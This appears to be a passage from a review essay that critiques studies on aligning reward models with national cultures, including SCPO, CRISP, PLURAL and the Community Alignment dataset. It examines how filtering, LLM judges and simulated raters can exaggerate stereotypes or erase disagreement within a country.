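### Training only on what sets a country apart

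With the filter alone, the reward model learned only from a country's differences. It did best on the distinctive pairs but worse than chance overall, because it got nearly two thirds of the shared pairs wrong. The general model had favoured the wrong response in every pair the filtered model learned from, so the filtered model seems to have learned partly to reverse the general model's judgments.

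Filtering can also make a minority preference look like a consensus. Suppose 60% of raters in Chile prefer response A to response B, and the general model correctly gives A a probability of 0.6. The filter keeps only the choices of the 40%, so the reward model learns that Chileans prefer B. If Canadians split the same way, the Canadian model has the same error, and the two models misrepresent both countries without making them look different from each other.

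Weights have the opposite effect. Without the filter, they made the reward models less accurate on distinctive pairs than ordinary fine-tuning did, because they reduce the influence of the pairs on which local raters differ most from the general model. The tuned combination performs much like ordinary fine-tuning on distinctive pairs.

SCPO's overall advantage is also small, at 1.3 percentage points, and may come partly from tuning. The chosen settings, a threshold of 0.7 and $T = 1.1$, scored highest when Oh and colleagues varied each setting and measured accuracy on what appear to be the same test pairs. Some of the test sets are also small, and the percentages for Mexico are consistent with a set of only about 122 pairs. With Tülu 3, a larger general model, tuned SCPO reached 61.8%, compared with 62.9% for ordinary fine-tuning and 62.6% for the model without fine-tuning.

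Selecting pairs by disagreement did help when Oh and colleagues combined it with weights. The filter averaged 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random selection of the same size. They advise developers who want stronger cultural alignment to lower the threshold, but their own results give a reason not to. At a threshold of 0.1, accuracy rose to 53.7% on distinctive pairs but fell to 45.6% on all local pairs, so a model tuned this way would be worse overall at predicting what local people want.

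### Why a distinctive choice may not be a national one

People can disagree with the general model for reasons unrelated to nationality. One Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese, and preferred a reply that addressed the question to one that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The general model strongly favoured the second, which reads like a message from another learner. A South African who asked how many countries use the death penalty preferred an answer that gave a number to one that said a precise number was difficult to give. The filter kept both pairs, though neither preference seems specific to the person's country.

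Some of the strongest disagreements involve responses with obvious faults. In one of the most extreme examples, a response about how many slices a cheesecake makes breaks off into computer code. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that some disagreements may be rating errors, and say that the distinctive pairs shouldn't be taken as a country's authentic values. They also observe that the pairs with high weights often differ in tone, style or depth of explanation.

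The share of distinctive pairs in each country is only loosely related to cultural distance. With the OpenAssistant model, 40% of Canadian pairs were distinctive, compared with 36% of South African pairs, although Canadians' survey answers are very close to Americans'. Tülu 3 gives a more plausible order, with Canada lowest at 31% and Mexico highest at 48%. Even so, it would be surprising if nationality explained nearly a third of Canadians' choices.

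A stereotype is a belief about a group, such as that Mexicans put family first. A reward model trained on distinctive pairs would favour that stereotype only if the pairs contained it, and many of them are about something else. SCPO's filter resembles Bordalo and colleagues' model of stereotypes because both give extra weight to what differs from a comparison group. But SCPO compares against a reward model's predictions, so it also treats that model's mistakes as distinctive of the country. Oh and colleagues tested each model only on its own country. Testing the Chilean reward model on Mexican and Canadian pairs would help show how much of what it learned was specific to Chile.

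### Using survey answers to test a reward model

Oh and colleagues also tested their models on GlobalOpinionQA. They gave each reward model a survey question as the prompt and each answer option as a response, and compared its scores with the share of people who chose each option. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, average similarity was 83.0 for the general model and 89.7 for SCPO. Group preference optimization, an earlier method that adds a separate network to predict a group's preferences, scored 83.3.

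The average covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which the researchers chose from the countries where SCPO had done best on PRISM. Similarity rose by about nine points in three of them and fell slightly in Australia. The comparison leaves out the models with ordinary fine-tuning on local pairs, so it doesn't show whether the gain came from SCPO or from local training in general.

The improvement may have little to do with national opinion. If local training brings the scores of different options closer together, the scores will match a divided population better whatever the country. Similarly, when Cao and colleagues trained language models on survey answers, much of the gain remained when the prompt named the wrong country. Oh and colleagues report no such check. They also do not compare the differences between countries in the reward models' scores with those in people's opinions,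 although the same data would allow this comparison and it would directly measure whether the models exaggerate national differences.

### One reward model for 19 cultures

In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a single reward model for 19 cultures, including those of Argentina, Germany, Iran, Japan and Vietnam, that takes the culture as an input. The model scores advice about social situations, such as whether to open a gift in front of colleagues, rather than opinions on public issues.

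Its training data began with 1,636 cultural norms from three existing benchmarks. One benchmark stated its norms directly, and a language model extracted norms from the correct answers to quiz questions in the other two. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then placed each norm in up to three settings and wrote a scenario and a question that called for the norm without stating it. Another copy of GPT-5.5 answered the question without being given the norm. If its answer didn't match the norm, other copies revised the scenario or advised on a new answer, for up to five rounds. Nearly every norm was kept in at least one scenario, so this process mostly revised the scenarios until a language model could infer the intended norm from them.

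Several language models then wrote responses to each scenario. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was given the norm and scored each response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate the recommended action was. Two responses to the same scenario could form a training pair if their scores differed. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley-Terry model.

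They first tested the reward models with best-of-N. On NormCompass, their own set of 222 scenarios, a randomly chosen response scored 3.60 out of 5. When the larger CRISP model chose from 16 responses, the score rose to 3.92, compared with 3.83 for the best general reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. The judge that labelled the training data also graded this test and was again shown the norm, so the test partly measures how well CRISP learned that judge's standards.

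CultureForest, a benchmark with a different grader, gives more independent evidence. CRISP raised the score from 56.9 to 60.2, while every general reward model did slightly worse than random selection when choosing among 16 responses. Yuan and colleagues also used CRISP to train three language models by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results with the CRISP reward alone and with an extra reward for explanations that draw on the relevant norm.

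| Language model | NormCompass: before, CRISP, with extra reward | CultureForest: before, CRISP, with extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.27, 3.69, 3.86 | 56.2, 57.6, 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.71, 3.95, 4.01 | 60.1, 60.1, 58.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 2.29, 3.02, 3.09 | 39.9, 51.8, 53.7 |

Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to 58.8 mainly to answers in an invalid format. Overall, the results are good evidence that training with the reward model makes language models follow stated norms more often. They don't show how many people in each culture follow those norms.

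### What a single norm leaves out

In one example, a colleague in Germany receives a farewell gift. The norm there is to open a gift on receiving it, so the preferred response recommends opening it in front of the group. Another response suggests thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. General reward models scored the second response higher, while CRISP scored the first higher, as intended.

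Suppose that 70% of Germans would open the gift at once, and that 40% of people in another country would. Country then explains about 9% of the variance in what people do. If the judge applies each country's majority norm, it prefers opening the gift in every German pair and waiting in every pair from the other country, so country explains 100% of the variance in the labels. A reward model trained on Germans' real choices would score opening the gift $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher than waiting. If every German label is for opening the gift, the Bradley-Terry model has no finite best gap between the two scores, and the gap keeps growing until training stops. Weak optimization would preserve the 70/30 split if the reward model were trained on real choices, but it can't restore disagreement that the labels have removed.

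Under the scoring instructions, the judge should accept reasonable responses that fit the norm and the situation. Advising someone to check local customs or preferences counts as a solution only if it leads to a culturally suitable action. In practice, asking a German colleague whether they would like to open the gift now might be better than assuming so.

To check the judge, two people also scored 100 of the responses. Like the judge, they had seen the norm. Their agreement with the judge was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly higher than their agreement with each other (0.70). This shows that GPT-5.6 Sol applied the norms much as people would, but not that members of each culture accept those norms.

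These tests all measure whether answers are appropriate or show cultural knowledge, not how varied a trained model's answers are or how it treats someone who departs from a norm. Yuan and colleagues caution that their data may simplify varied practices and that developers shouldn't use it to make assumptions about individuals. A norm in the labels can accurately describe what most people do, but a model could still apply it to everyone.

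### Choices made by real people

Real people's choices can show disagreement, but only if enough people judge the same responses. PRISM has one rater per prompt, so if a Chilean prefers a religious answer, the data can't show whether most Chileans would. The dataset covers 75 countries, but Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) point out in *PLURAL* that more than 40% of its participants come from the United States and the United Kingdom. Nine participants are from India, nine from Japan and one from Brazil.

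The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, is better suited to learning how preferences differ within a country. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses. Where enough of those people come from one country, a developer can estimate how preferences are split there and check whether a reward model reproduces that split.

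Raters also need to choose between responses that express different values. Language models usually give secular answers, so a rater who would prefer a religious one may never see it. In *Cultivating Pluralism*, four responses sampled from a model in the usual way included at least one with traditional values only 15% of the time, averaged over models. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60%. *Cultivating Pluralism* also used a language model to relabel PRISM's responses according to a chosen set of values. Training on these labels barely changed which values a model expressed, because the responses were too alike. Models trained on more diverse responses beat the original models in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons.

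This may help explain why so many of the disagreements in SCPO are about tone and style. If neither response expresses a religious view, a rater's choice can't reveal how they feel about religion. A reward model trained on such pairs could end up with neither a national stereotype about religion nor accurate information about national opinion.

Offering more diverse responses can make a country look more polarized than it is. If every response takes a strong position, moderate people have to choose an extreme one. The separate survey of 15,000 people in *Cultivating Pluralism* avoided this by including a balanced response. In all five countries, average choices clustered around the balanced position, with many individuals on either side.

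### Language models as national raters

Hiring raters in dozens of countries is expensive, so developers may be tempted to have a language model play them instead. The reward model then learns any errors in how the language model plays them. If people in country A split 60/40 on a question but the model playing them splits 90/10, the reward model learns the exaggerated majority, and even weak optimization passes the exaggeration on to the model being trained.

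The persona's error can also reverse which answer gets the higher reward. On the question about sex between unmarried adults, simulated raters who answered as Anthropic's early model did for Russians would put the reward for "morally unacceptable" about 5.0 above that for "morally acceptable". Russians' own answers would put "morally acceptable" ahead by about 0.3. Training on the simulated raters' reward would therefore push a model further towards the stereotype.

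Agarwal and colleagues reduce this risk by basing each simulated rater on a real person's answers. Their dataset, PLURAL, draws on the combined World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which together cover 92 countries. They selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of sex, age and education. A language model used each respondent's profile and answers to related questions to write five requests for advice, each with one response the person would supposedly prefer and one they would reject. This produced about 500,000 pairs.

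Because the pairs start from individuals, people who disagree in the survey should also disagree in the dataset. Agarwal and colleagues compared how far apart respondents from the same country were in the survey and in the generated pairs, and found that the two patterns matched closely. But they first divided the distances in each dataset by that dataset's average, so the check would not have detected it if the language models had made all 500 people in the comparison half as different from one another. The instructions also called for strong arguments on both sides, so someone with a mild opinion may end up with preferences as firm as those of someone with a strong opinion.

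Agarwal and colleagues compared simulated raters with and without survey answers for India. For the raters without survey answers, they took about 1,300 personas mentioning India from the PersonaHub collection and wrote preference pairs using the same procedure. They then used direct preference optimization to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 5,000 pairs of each kind, and compared the results with India's scores in GLOBE, a study of middle managers that rates societies on nine cultural dimensions. The persona-based pairs reduced the error by 7.0% and the survey-based pairs by 18.1%.

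Real answers therefore gave the model information that the personas lacked. The error score treats an exaggerated answer and an overly Western one alike, so the comparison doesn't show that the persona-based pairs were stereotyped. It also covers only one country.

### Trained models that end up too similar

Training on PLURAL made different countries' models too similar on average. Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of the same Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, then had a language model rate the models' answers to 900 dilemmas on the nine GLOBE dimensions. The countries' real profiles differ by an average of 0.494 points on a seven-point scale, while the trained models differed by 0.089, or 18% as much.

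Much of what the models learned must have been common to several countries. Training on the full set of Indian pairs reduced the average error for India from 1.304 to 0.943 points, so the model's profile moved by at least 0.36 points, about four times the average distance between the five trained models.

Real training often stops well short of the best policy, so it may not exaggerate national differences where majorities disagree, as optimization did in the calculation for countries A and B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses retained 23% of the differences between countries after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The second pass changed the result more than the choice of method did, which suggests that incomplete training explains part of the similarity across countries. Safety training may also limit some changes, since scores on gender equality barely moved. The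 models always gave their most likely answer, so the test can't measure how much variety remained within each country.

Agarwal and colleagues also asked people in India, Brazil and Japan whether the trained model's answer or the original model's was more typical of values commonly held in their country. They used 36 dilemmas on which the two models differed most. Evaluators chose the trained model's answer with a probability of 0.72 in India, 0.71 in Japan and 0.58 in Brazil, though the result for Brazil was not clearly above chance.

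This wording measures what people believe about their country, much as Terracciano and colleagues did when they asked people to rate the typical member of their own culture. A response can win because it fits the national stereotype, whether or not most people share the values it expresses. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society emphasizes harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. A reward model trained on judgments of typicality would learn from that answer to score harmony higher, while one trained on the evaluator's own preferences would not. The researchers also asked which response matched each evaluator's own values, but did not report those results because the sample was too small to represent a country. Comparing the two kinds of answer in larger samples would show where rewarding typicality departs from what people prefer.
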